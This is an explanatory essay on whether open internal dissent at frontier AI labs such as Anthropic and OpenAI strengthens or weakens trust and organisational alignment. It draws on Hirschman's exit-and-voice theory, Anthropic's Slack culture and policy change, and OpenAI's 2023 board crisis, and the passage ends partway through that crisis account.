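# Open internal dissent at AI labs: does it strengthen or weaken alignment and trust?

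## What open dissent, alignment and trust mean in an AI lab

Open internal dissent means disagreeing with a company's leaders or decisions where colleagues can see it. In 2026 it became a public issue at the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of these companies let staff contradict their leaders in front of everyone, and say this builds trust and a common direction. Other people worry that it slows decisions, creates factions and puts secrets at risk.

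In an interview that Lenny's Newsletter published in April 2026, Anthropic's head of growth, Amol Avasare, described an employee challenging the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic staff each keep a "notebook" channel on the messaging service Slack, where they post their thoughts for colleagues to read. The employee wrote in Amodei's channel that they didn't appreciate how he had put certain things at a company-wide meeting, and a big debate followed. Avasare said that Anthropic encourages such challenges and that they lead to trust, but didn't say what the employee objected to or whether Amodei gave way. Whether the story supports Avasare's claim about trust depends partly on what one means by "trust" and by "alignment", the word usually paired with it.

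### Two meanings of alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Organisational alignment is agreement among an organisation's members on its aims, and willingness to carry out its decisions. Agreement and willingness don't always go together. A researcher may share Anthropic's aims completely but refuse to work on a particular release, while a colleague may do everything the company asks without believing in any of it. Many technology companies try to manage this with a rule known as "disagree and commit", under which people argue before a decision and carry it out afterwards, even if they lost the argument.

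AI alignment and organisational alignment overlap when staff disagree about whether the company's own models are safe. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) summarises an Axios investigation that drew on more than two dozen anonymous interviews. Some researchers reportedly believe that people will always be able to control AI models, however powerful the models become, while others reportedly think the field has crossed a critical threshold and want all training of new models to stop. This technical dispute about AI alignment also weakens the companies' organisational alignment, since the two camps can hardly agree on what to do next. Stronger organisational alignment would not necessarily make anyone safer, because a company's entire staff could agree to release a dangerous model.

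### Who trusts whom

Trust is the willingness of one person or group to rely on another's honesty and competence when doing so could harm them. In *At What Level (and in Whom) We Trust*, Fulmer and Gelfand (2012) reviewed the research on trust in organisations and sorted it by level (individual, team or organisation) and, within each level, by whom people trust.

Staff at a lab trust their leaders when they rely on them to, for example, be truthful about risks or keep a promise about safety. They may still trust leaders who overrule them if they think the decision was made fairly. Researchers call the perceived fairness of a decision process, as distinct from its outcome, procedural justice. Colleagues also have to trust one another. Part of that trust is psychological safety, a shared belief that team members can speak up or admit an error without punishment. Leaders have to trust their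 staff too, mostly not to discuss internal matters outside the lab. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job*, described how Amodei shared his thoughts openly on Slack from Anthropic's early days, trusting employees to keep them confidential, and continued to do so as the company grew and raised tens of billions of dollars.

One message in the chief executive's channel can raise trust in some of these relationships and lower it in others. If Amodei answers well, staff may trust him more, while a colleague who found the complaint petty may trust its writer less. If somebody then passes the thread to a reporter, leaders have reason to trust everyone in the channel less, including those who only read it. So anyone who claims that open dissent "builds trust" should specify who trusts whom. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that when OpenAI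 dismissed three employees in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, it accused them of breaking a "deep level of trust", meaning the company's trust in its staff.

### The forms dissent takes

Communication scholars commonly sort dissent by its audience. *Development and Validation of the Organizational Dissent Scale* (Kassing, 1998) defines organisational dissent as expressing disagreement or contradictory opinions about an organisation's practices, policies and operations. Kassing calls dissent "articulated" when employees express it to someone above them who can act on it. "Latent" dissent is expressed to colleagues, often because raising it with superiors seems risky or futile. "Displaced" dissent is expressed to family and friends.

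A reply in Amodei's notebook fits this scheme badly because it goes both upward to the leader and sideways to people who were privately thinking the same thing. Family and friends also poorly represent an AI researcher's outside audience, since a single post can reach reporters, lawmakers and rival companies. A longer list is more useful for frontier developers.

| Form of dissent | Who sees it | What leaders learn from it |
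|---|---|---|
| Private word | One manager | The objection, if the manager passes it on |
| Formal report | Whoever has the job of handling it, such as a compliance officer or the board | The objection in detail, with a record that it exists |
| Open internal argument | Any colleague in the channel or the meeting | The objection, and some idea of how many people share it |
| Public statement by serving staff | Anyone | The same, at the same time as competitors and governments |
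| Resignation | Colleagues, and the public if the person explains it | That somebody was unhappy enough to go; the reason only if they give it |
| Leak | A reporter, then anyone | That somebody broke confidence, though seldom who or why |

Only the open internal argument and the public statement are open dissent in the full sense, because in both a serving employee disagrees in view of colleagues. In practice, one form can lead to another. In September 2026 Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote publicly of wondering for the first time whether things were moving too fast. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) recounted that hours later the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that neither company was acting responsibly. Coxon's resignation led several colleagues to endorse those concerns publicly while keeping their jobs. Slack arguments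 can also become public. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) drew on internal messages that OpenAI staff had written to one another.

### Voice, exit and loyalty

Most people now describe the choice between arguing and leaving in terms from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970). "Exit" means withdrawing from an organisation that disappoints its members or customers, and "voice" means trying to change it from inside. Exit is quick and hard to ignore, but management learns very little about what went wrong from a resignation without an explanation. Voice includes an explanation, but it takes time, can bring reprisals, and often achieves nothing unless other people join in.

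In Hirschman's original account, exit and voice tend to replace each other. Someone who can easily leave has less reason to stay and fight. The people who leave first are often the ones who noticed the decline early and would have complained most effectively. Hirschman had seen this in Nigeria's railways and in public schools, where the departure of the most quality-conscious customers or the most valuable members "fatally weakened" voice. Managers who dislike criticism may welcome this. Loyalty, the third term, is the attachment that keeps people there long enough to speak up.

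But the possibility of exit can also strengthen voice. A company has more reason to heed an objection from someone who might resign than the same objection from someone who can't, provided that the person has somewhere to go and the company would miss them. Actual departures can also strengthen voice. *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (Hirschman, 1993) revisits the theory in light of 1989, when East Germans fled west in large numbers while others protested in the streets, and the combination brought down the government. Some of the demonstrators adopted a slogan about staying, and activists in Leipzig told Hirschman in 1992 that one of its meanings was "you won't get rid of us".

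Leaving and speaking up are separate decisions, and a person can do both or neither. Hirschman allowed for this in 1970 when he described the hippies, whose withdrawal from American society was so spectacular that it came close to voice. Coxon's resignation belongs in the same category. A lab can therefore learn little from counting departures. It matters whether the people who leave explain why, and whether those who remain take up the argument or decide there is no point.

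### Why frontier developers are unusual

Most companies could not have an argument like the one in Amodei's notebook and would not try. AI companies differ partly because of their origins. Curi writes that many of the leading ones began as idealistic research labs with scientific cultures that prized openness and collaboration. Scientists expect to tell senior people when they are wrong, and when a company hires hundreds of them, they bring that expectation with them.

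Bargaining power is probably the larger part of the explanation. The best AI researchers are so scarce that competition for them pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and Curi notes that employers also let them post largely as they please about the AI race. They can also change jobs easily. In the summer of 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic within about a month, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Under Hirschman's original theory, such easy exit should leave the labs rather quiet. Yet researchers speak up, which better fits the later version of the theory, in which leaders listen because the speaker could leave. The evidence from star researchers may therefore have little bearing on a recruiter or a junior engineer, whose departure nobody would report.

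Being able to move easily to another lab does not help, though, if a researcher's complaint is about the whole industry, for example that every leading lab is racing too fast. Hirschman mocked the comfort that Americans took in being able to switch from firm A to firm B when two or three giants ran the market. The researcher's remaining options are to argue inside the lab, speak in public, or leave the field.

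Many staff also joined for a mission. Avasare arrived at Anthropic somewhat sceptical of its stated purpose, making the transition to powerful AI go well for humanity, but came to believe that people inside took it even more seriously than they let on outside. An employee loyal to the mission may feel bound to attack the company for its sake, and will look disloyal to a manager for it. Not everyone joins for the mission, though. A source told Axios that Amodei has worried about recruits who come for the money.

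AI labs have more to lose from mishandling dissent because they hold secrets that competitors badly want, and people take secrets with them when they change jobs. Apple is suing OpenAI, which now employs more than 400 former Apple staff, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of prospective hires. Arguments about safety often depend on this sort of information, such as what an unreleased model can do, so it is hard to have them openly while keeping that information confidential.

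The other feature is how high staff believe the stakes are. According to Wright's summary, employees at OpenAI and Anthropic fear that internal systems are becoming too powerful ever to release safely. Someone who believes a decision could end in catastrophe has much less reason to commit to it after losing the argument than someone who has lost an argument about pricing. A lab that expects its staff to "disagree and commit" is therefore asking more of them than most other employers ever do.

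### How to read the evidence

Most of what outsiders know about these arguments comes from people with a stake in how they look. Avasare, an executive at a company that competes for recruits, reports never having met a colleague who had mentally checked out. Avasare may be sincere, but a company is unlikely to choose a podcast guest who challenged Amodei and came to regret it.

People also disagree about what shaped OpenAI's position on regulation. Researchers say they helped push the company from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company has a lot of internal debate and that its policy positions come from what it sees in its own technology. Each account makes the people giving it look good, and both could be partly right.

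Leaked messages are better evidence than memories because they record who wrote what and when. But someone chose which ones to leak, and a Slack thread doesn't record the colleagues who read it, thought the objectors were wrong and didn't reply. Anonymous interviews have a similar weakness. Two dozen of them can establish that there is a rift at OpenAI and Anthropic, but can hardly show how much of the staff is on each side. Former employees can speak more freely than current ones, but they are also the people who found it hardest to stay. Coxon's account is somewhat more credible because colleagues backed it at some risk to themselves.

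Silence is the hardest thing to interpret. Employees at a quiet lab may be content, or there may be a chilling effect, in which employees who were never punished themselves keep quiet because they saw what happened to others. An open lab produces more quarrels for reporters to find, so counting quarrels tends to make it look more divided than a quiet one. Readers also can't easily tell whether a heated thread shows task conflict, which is disagreement about the work or a decision, or relationship conflict, which is the personal friction and dislike that can grow out of task conflict.

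Google DeepMind shows why press coverage of dissent should be read with caution. Curi's account of rebellion in the industry is almost entirely about OpenAI and Anthropic, and mentions Google only because its employees signed open letters with employees of those two companies. Google DeepMind's researchers may be happier or more careful, or fewer of them may talk to Axios. Press coverage alone can't show which explanation is right. It would help more to know what happened to the last few people who objected, and whether junior staff object as readily as famous ones.

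## The case that challenging leaders openly builds trust

Anthropic's own people have made the fullest public case for open dissent, and they argue mostly from experience. In the Lenny's Newsletter interview, Avasare said that public challenges lead to trust, and he credited the company's openness, mission and people with a sense of togetherness he had never known in another job. Two months earlier, Dario Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that being "entirely unfiltered" with employees makes Anthropic a better place to work and more likely to achieve its mission, because everyone agrees on the mission and debates how best to accomplish it.

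Avasare and Amodei differ slightly on cause and effect. Avasare sees open argument as producing trust, while Amodei said he can be unfiltered because Anthropic tries to hire people it trusts, which makes trust the starting point. If Amodei is right, trust at the company may come more from hiring than from open argument.

### How the practice works

Amodei told the podcast that he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on Anthropic's culture. The company has 2,500 employees, so he can no longer follow every model and product closely, but he can still influence whether people work together or against each other. He sees people fighting among themselves at some other AI companies, which he didn't name, and he thinks the infighting has got worse as those companies have grown.

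Every two weeks, Dario Amodei speaks to the whole company for an hour from a three- or four-page document, in a talk that staff call a "Dario Vision Quest". He covers new models, products, the rest of the industry and geopolitics, explains what he and the other leaders are thinking, and then takes questions. According to the website Founded, he uses no slides and also discusses the company's missteps. Amodei believes that speaking to staff directly achieves something that a message passed down through six levels of management can't.

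Between talks, Amodei writes on Slack, often in reply to a question, something he has noticed, or a worry raised in an internal survey. Founded reports that his long posts draw equally long replies, which form a running archive of the company's debates. The surveys also let him hear from people who would never contradict him in his own channel.

The staff notebooks are open across departments. Avasare said that anyone can join researchers' notebooks and learn whatever they want. Someone in sales can therefore read what a researcher thinks of an unreleased model, if the researcher writes about it.

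Much of the writing in the notebooks, however, goes from leaders to staff. Avasare described them as a way for a leader to "scale your beliefs and views" across a fast-growing organisation. He had recently posted about being comfortable leaving money on the table, and engineers new to his team read it and realised that Anthropic worked differently from their previous employers. Without such posts, he said, an influx of new people can cause "drift" in strategy. The Washington Post, in a passage quoted by Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), described Amodei as leading through essays, Slack memos and the twice-monthly talks, and credited his output with establishing "a constellation of beliefs". Amodei therefore uses the channel where employees can contradict him as one of his main tools for getting thousands of people to think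 alike.

AI systems read the notebooks as well. When the interviewer, Lenny Rachitsky, suggested that the posts were useful data for everyone's AI agents, Avasare agreed. The episode's page, titled *Head of Growth (Anthropic): “Claude is growing itself at this point”*, lists among its topics how he uses Cowork, an Anthropic product, to detect misalignment between teams in Slack. Such a tool might help a manager notice an objection they would otherwise have missed, but it might also make a cautious employee hesitate to post one.

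Anthropic is not the first company to praise people who speak up. Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, places it in a trend that includes Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, who now sits on Anthropic's board. The site also mentions a 2018 letter in which Elon Musk told Tesla staff to communicate by the shortest path rather than through the chain of command. But Musk's rule is about speed, and employees could follow it without disagreeing with anyone.

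### From an objection to trust

Neither Amodei nor Avasare spells out how a public argument turns into trust. With the gaps filled in, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. An employee who objects tells leaders something they didn't know.
2. Because colleagues are watching, leaders have to answer with reasons.
3. Colleagues see that the objector comes to no harm, and become readier to object themselves.
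4. People who lose the argument understand why they lost, so they trust the leaders more and carry out the decision more willingly.

There is some evidence that objections bring information to leaders. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that in February 2025 Amodei received a Slack message about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic was days away from releasing. Senior members of the safety team feared that without the right safeguards the model could help someone create bioweapons. A chief executive badly needs to hear this, but the warning came from senior people whose job was to look for such dangers, and it might have reached the chief executive of a much less open company too. A warning from a junior employee in another department, who had no duty to give one, would be better evidence that the notebooks help. The only objection Avasare described was to how Amodei had put something at a meeting.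 It told Amodei how his words were received, which is useful but much less important than learning that a model is dangerous.

The accounts best support the idea that leaders give reasons. Amodei explains himself at length, by his own account and those of Avasare and Founded, and an audience gives him an incentive to do so. If he ignores a private message, only the sender knows, whereas thousands of people can see an unanswered post in his channel. Amodei says he is frank because he wants a reputation for telling the company the truth, which includes acknowledging problems and avoiding what he calls "corpo speak". Leaders have something to lose by admitting bad news, so employees who have heard Amodei admit a mistake have better grounds for believing him when he says that a model is safe. Candour from the top is different from openness to challenge, though, because a chief executive could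 be frank for years without ever changing his mind.

It is harder to establish whether objecting is safe. Avasare's story shows that at least one person thought it safe enough to try. But he didn't say whether that person was a famous researcher or a new recruit, or what happened to them afterwards. Colleagues judge safety by what happens over the following months, such as whether the objector still gets good projects, and they can't learn much about that from a debate that ends well on the day. Avasare also runs a department, so he sees the culture from a comfortable position. His host, Rachitsky, may not be neutral either, because the episode's page discloses that he may be an investor in the companies discussed.

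None of these accounts quotes anyone who lost an argument. Amodei and Avasare only assert or imply that losing in the open makes people more willing to go along. The idea is plausible, and psychologists have studied it in other workplaces, but an executive's impression that colleagues took defeat well is weak evidence that they did.

Avasare did give one example of a leader yielding. He sorts the controversial experiments his growth team proposes into two groups. He rules out some whatever their results might be, including any that would compromise AI safety. He merely dislikes the others, and he may let someone run one if they have conviction and a good hypothesis. This is a good way to handle disagreement because the result can show who was right. It works for a sign-up page, where a bad experiment does little harm and is easy to reverse. It can't settle an argument about whether to train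 a dangerous model, because the test would require training it.

In the memoir *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, former employee Vendrov (2026) recalls telling one of the co-founders in 2022, before joining the company in a junior role, that the government would do nothing about AI until far too late. The co-founder replied that this was wrong, that serious people in Washington were watching closely, and that "they trust me". Vendrov, who reconstructed the dialogue from memory, identifies this as the moment of deciding to join. This appears to fit the argument, since Vendrov disagreed with a leader and came away with more trust. But Vendrov had no way of checking the answer, and a confident reply can win people over whether or not it is a good one.

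### Open debate among people who already agree

A company can let its staff say anything and still hear little disagreement if it hires people who think alike. This is probably the most serious problem for Anthropic's case, because the company openly selects people who believe in its mission.

Every candidate at Anthropic has a culture interview with an employee nominated to conduct it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes one applicant who was asked how they would feel if Anthropic someday abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety trade-offs that could reduce revenue. A former employee said the company suggests questions to interviewers without fully scripting them. Candidates must also describe a moral dilemma they have faced and how they handled it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job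 interviews*, which cites Bloomberg Businessweek, these interviews are more intense than those at other companies, and failing one virtually ends a candidate's chances.

The question about the stock seems to be fairly new. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, has said that the company has held culture interviews since its first day, but two former employees told Axios that they didn't always include this question. Posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, show candidates getting it in 2025. The question also now involves much more money. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time*, gave the company's value in February as $380 billion. By June an updated version, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture*, put it at $965 billion.

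One candidate wrote on Blind that they had honestly told an interviewer they wouldn't be happy to see the stock go to zero, and would want to do good while building a self-sustaining business. The interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. If Anthropic rejects many people like this, it loses the people most likely to tell Amodei that a costly safety decision is a mistake. People at the other extreme, who think nobody should build models like Anthropic's, mostly don't apply. Republic World's *‘Support Open Source, Get Rejected?’ Anthropic Hiring Sparks ‘Culture Bias’ Row Online* reports a narrower complaint, that Anthropic turns away supporters of open-source AI, but the report is based on one candidate's post on a developer forum and deserves little weight.

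In a Stanford interview published by McDowell (2026), Daniela Amodei said that co-founders should make sure they have the same picture of what they are building. Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI and wanted something a little different from it, so they were "pre-selected" for a shared vision. She put equal stress on knowing how to fight. She and Dario have been arguing and making up for almost 40 years, and between them they had managed all the other founders at OpenAI, so the group already knew how to give each other feedback. This is a convincing explanation of why seven old friends and colleagues can argue safely, but it doesn't help an engineer who joined last month and has never met any of them.

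Some outsiders think Anthropic's employees are too devoted to its mission. Palazzolo wrote in *The Cult of Anthropic* that the company has perhaps the most ideologically devoted staff of any model developer, and that some researchers call it "cultish". But it is easy to call a successful rival cultish, and strong belief in a mission doesn't prove that people are afraid to question how the company pursues it.

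Defenders have a good answer to part of this. The Decoder also reports that Anthropic expects candidates to think critically about the company itself, so an applicant who simply admires it may do badly. The question about the stock may even favour people who will later dissent, because someone who can accept losing a fortune for safety has less to fear from annoying the chief executive than someone waiting to sell their shares. People who share an aim may also find it easier to argue about everything else, since they don't have to wonder whether a critic wants the project to fail. Amodei made this point when he said that staff have faith that everyone else is there for the right reason.

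Hiring has not produced a uniform workforce either. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company of true believers, people hoping to profit from its stock market listing, and effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI are also divided over whether people can keep control of advanced AI, which is about as large a disagreement as an AI company could have. So it seems too strong to object that Anthropic's staff all think the same. The objection is more persuasive about particular opinions, such as the Blind writer's view that a healthy business is part of doing good, because people who hold them may never be hired and so never get a notebook.

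### Whether leaders have to listen

Even if Anthropic did hire people with every sort of opinion, its leaders could still read all the objections, answer them politely and do what they had planned. None of the accounts describes a vote, a deadline for replying, or a rule that a serious objection delays a release. The pressure on Amodei comes entirely from having an audience. Digital Today mentions a view that whether such a culture makes a company more competitive depends more on how responsibly the company reviews objections and acts on them than on openness itself. This seems true of trust as well, because staff who see their leaders answer every complaint but never act on one will eventually stop complaining.

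Quiroz-Gutierrez compares Amodei's bluntness to the "radical transparency" of Ray Dalio, who founded the investment firm Bridgewater Associates. Dalio encourages employees to give honest feedback even to senior colleagues, and argues that this raises the company's standards. Some critics say that such a culture could instead make employees more closed off. If anyone may criticise anyone in front of everyone, sharing a half-formed idea becomes risky, and people learn to keep such ideas to themselves. A boss's criticism of an employee also does more damage than the reverse. In Avasare's story an employee challenges Amodei, so it doesn't show how employees feel when Amodei disagrees sharply with them while thousands of colleagues read along.

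The comparison is weak, though, because Quiroz-Gutierrez bases it on Amodei's plain speaking and doesn't say that the two firms share any particular procedure. Even if Dalio's critics are right about Bridgewater, a voluntary notebook might not have the same effect.

Staff can also argue only about what they know. Vendrov now calls Anthropic a massive organisation with "many silos and secrets", but admits to having very little idea of what goes on there overall. So Avasare's remark that people can learn whatever they want from the notebooks must have limits, and those limits are probably tightest for the highest-stakes decisions.

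Some critics from the effective altruism movement say that Anthropic's leaders are untrustworthy and that their openness with staff helps to hide it. They say the leaders gave early investors and others the impression that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, then released models that did. Some employees have answered that this was never an explicit commitment, only something the company was broadly trying to do at the time. Employees also describe Amodei answering hard questions on Slack convincingly. The critics see this as a reason for caution, because someone who is very good at reassuring clever people can leave them with a false impression without telling a direct lie.

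This argument is weaker than its supporters think, since an honest leader with good reasons would also be convincing. But it does show a weakness in Avasare's case. Employees who leave a debate reassured have learnt that Amodei argues well, and they need other evidence to tell whether what he said was true. The best evidence would be a record of whether leaders kept the promises they made in past debates.

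Defenders would point out that Anthropic refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its technology, losing government contracts as a result, and limited access to Mythos, its most capable model for cyber operations, because of safety concerns. Axios notes that these decisions may not have cost the company money overall. After the dispute with the military, the Claude app reached number one in the US app stores. The decisions are still what one would expect from leaders who meant what they told their staff, although Axios gives no sign that employees' objections led to them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company, calls its safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

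Defenders can also reply that trust doesn't require leaders to give way, because staff who could block any decision they disliked would have less need to trust anyone. That is fair, but it means Avasare's claim is about how people feel after losing an argument, which the accounts from Anthropic don't describe.

### The 2026 policy change as a test

In early 2026 Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will have in place as its models become more capable. It dropped a pledge not to continue training its AI beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic attributed the change to competitive pressures and a lack of regulation, and that critics saw it as a move away from the company's founding safety-first identity.

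The decision to drop the pledge is a much better test of open dissent than a complaint about how Amodei phrased something. The pledge was a promise from leaders about the subject staff care about most, and some employees had presumably joined Anthropic partly because of it. There were also serious arguments for dropping it, since a company that stops alone may just let rivals that care less about safety take the lead. If open challenge works as Avasare says, employees should have objected before the decision and leaders should have answered them. Either the new policy should show some effect of the argument, or those who lost it should be able to explain why it doesn't.

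Quiroz-Gutierrez doesn't report whether any of this happened. Anthropic's stated reasons concern competitors and governments, not its own employees, but a company would probably explain itself that way in public even after months of argument on Slack. The change can't count as evidence for either side until we know when staff first saw a draft, what they objected to, and how the draft differed from the final text. If their objections changed the wording, open dissent has influence at Anthropic. If they argued, lost, and still trusted Amodei afterwards, that would support Avasare more strongly, because it is easy to trust a leader who has just agreed with you. If most of them found out when the public did, the notebooks served only to explain a decision that leaders had already made.

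The change also shows that trusting leaders to be honest differs from trusting them to keep their promises, a distinction Avasare did not make. Blaming competition is rather frank, and a defender could say that Anthropic was being as direct as Amodei claims to be. An employee might well conclude that its leaders are honest, but might also conclude that they keep promises only until doing so becomes difficult, which is when a promise about safety is most needed. Candour on Slack cannot repair that second kind of trust, because the candid explanation is what damaged it.

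Open argument also matters more at Anthropic now that the pledge is gone. Under the old policy, the company was supposed to stop training if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards, regardless of the outcome of debates in Amodei's channel. Now a decision to stop depends more heavily on the judgment of Amodei and the other leaders, and therefore on whether employees can persuade them.

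## The concern that open challenge divides a company

Open challenge lets an employee who fails to persuade Amodei try again the next day with twenty colleagues. The concern is that constant argument leads staff to reopen decisions that leaders thought they had made, hardens opinions into factions, gives a veto to the researchers who are hardest to replace, and leaves outsiders unable to tell who speaks for the company. A person can have this concern without thinking that the objectors are wrong or that the leaders are wise.

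### Reopened decisions

In most companies, the people who have to carry out a decision stop arguing about it once it is made. An open channel lets anyone restart the argument, and as a company grows, more people might want to. If one in a hundred of Anthropic's 2,500 employees objects to something, its leaders have 25 people to answer, each of whom can see how well they answered the other 24. This ends in "analysis paralysis", in which a group keeps studying a choice because nobody will close the discussion. Delay hurts frontier developers more than most companies because their rivals keep training models in the meantime.

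OpenAI's policy on regulation is probably the best example. During the shift towards regulation that researchers say they helped to bring about, the company backed a transparency bill in Illinois but endorsed an independent auditing bill in California only at the last minute, as Curi reported in October 2026. Around the same time, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned political donation that some researchers had criticised. A company that settles its position late can do little more than support or oppose a bill that it could have helped to shape earlier.

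But the late position may still have been the better one, and leaders also reopen decisions. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes a list of complaints that Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, wrote in September 2022 and apparently gave to the chief executive, Sam Altman. She described "chaos and churn", with constant pressure to change priorities and move people between projects. A chief executive who keeps changing his mind can delay a project more than a thread of objections can, because staff have to act on what he says.

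### Factions

Someone who tells a manager privately that a contract is a mistake can easily change their mind later. If they said it in front of the whole company and eighty colleagues agreed, changing their mind means letting those colleagues down. Colleagues also learn who is on which side, which affects how they read messages about other subjects. Disagreement about the work (task conflict) then turns into personal friction (relationship conflict), a change that psychologists have studied in many kinds of team.

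Google, which owns Google DeepMind, had an unusually bad case of such division. Fortune (2024) reported that it fired 28 employees in April 2024 over a sit-in against its cloud contract with Israel. A day later, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a memo that the office was no place "to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". Another Fortune (2024) article called the memo a dramatic turnabout, since activism had been part of Google's culture from its start-up days. By then activism had "nearly consumed" the company, and one group had occupied a senior executive's office.

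The Google case mainly shows what happens when protest goes well beyond argument. Occupying an office is very different from replying to a Slack post, and Pichai complained about politics, not about arguments over the work. That distinction is harder to make at an AI lab, where selling a model to the military is both a political and a safety question.

Factions also form where few people argue openly. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, described one under oath in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). A memo he wrote in 2023 included an entry headed "Dario versus Greg, Ilya". According to the memo, Dario Amodei, while still at OpenAI, had wanted to run all of its research and have Greg Brockman fired, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, took no firm position. Sutskever thought Altman should have rejected Amodei's conditions, though he admitted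 not knowing exactly what they were, and he was on the other side of the dispute. If his account is roughly right, a few executives had split into camps, and Altman kept the split going by not taking a position. An open argument might have forced Altman to take one, or it might have drawn everyone else into the two camps.

### Researchers whom a lab can't afford to lose

This veto is informal and rests on researchers' threat to leave. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. According to Curi, any deal a lab makes with the Trump administration, with another lab or internationally will also have to satisfy its top scientists. Anthropic's researchers already complicated its efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon after the company clashed with senior officials early in 2026.

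A company lawyer may know far more about a Pentagon contract than a researcher does, and may think the researcher is wrong. Both can post in the same channel, but only the researcher's departure would worry the company's leaders. This complicates the claim that open argument builds trust. When a leader gives way to a famous scientist, colleagues can't tell whether the scientist had a good argument or the leader feared a resignation. If they suspect the leader was afraid, they learn that bargaining power matters more than reasons.

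But closing the channel wouldn't take away the researcher's power, which comes from the job market. The researcher could make the same demand in the chief executive's office, where the lawyer couldn't hear it or reply. Open dissent at least lets colleagues see who is pressing for what.

The veto may also be weaker than it looks. People close to the companies told Curi that executives had themselves adapted to a political backlash and to closer scrutiny of safety incidents. The executives now see some regulation as inevitable and try to make the rules as favourable as they can. If they would have changed course anyway, both the researchers and their critics exaggerate the researchers' influence.

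### Who speaks for the company

A government that negotiates with a lab needs to know whether the lab will keep its promises. Curi reports that more than 1,000 people, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have backed a petition on "pacing the frontier". Such a petition makes a lab's promises harder to judge, because an official could mistake it for company policy or conclude that the policy is about to change.

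Sources told Curi that policymakers in Washington were frustrated with AI companies that sometimes oppose regulatory proposals and sometimes support them. One source close to the administration said that OpenAI is "no longer seen as or acting as a leader in driving policy" and argued that its researchers had "neutered" the company. A White House official disagreed, calling OpenAI an incredible partner and pointing to the accord it had just signed with President Trump.

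Both people have reason to be biased. The official would want the White House's accord to look like a success, and a critic who preferred OpenAI when it resisted regulation would be likely to see its new position as weakness. But the official could point to a signed agreement, while the critic, at least as quoted, named no deal that had failed because of researchers.

Executives confuse outsiders even when their staff don't dissent in public. In late September, Curi and Fried (2026), in *The AI industry's contradictions take center stage in Washington, Silicon Valley*, described OpenAI preparing to release new products while attention was on an AI meeting in the capital. About three weeks after the "neutered" remark, Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported that sources close to the White House and Congress saw the industry's leaders themselves as a political liability,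 a complaint that would remain even if every researcher stopped posting.

### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

Both sides can cite as evidence the crisis in which OpenAI's directors fired Altman and he returned within five days. Much of the detail comes from a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now has a competing AI company. The case went to trial in spring 2026.

A nonprofit board oversaw OpenAI and could dismiss its chief executive. In late 2023 the board consisted of Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

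Murati had taken her concerns to Altman himself. In the 2022 document she asked him to bring doubts about her work directly to her, because hearing them from others undermined the company's leadership. One of her later concerns was about safety. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, and that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth.

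The independent directors also had complaints. Toner testified that they learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). McCauley said they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and were hearing of a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Altman rejected such descriptions at the trial, testifying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026).

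Sutskever turned these separate complaints into a case for dismissal. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. He and Murati had discussed it "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). When he confided in Toner and the other independent directors, they asked for screenshots. He wrote them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati.

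He sent the memo only to those three directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman knew about the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

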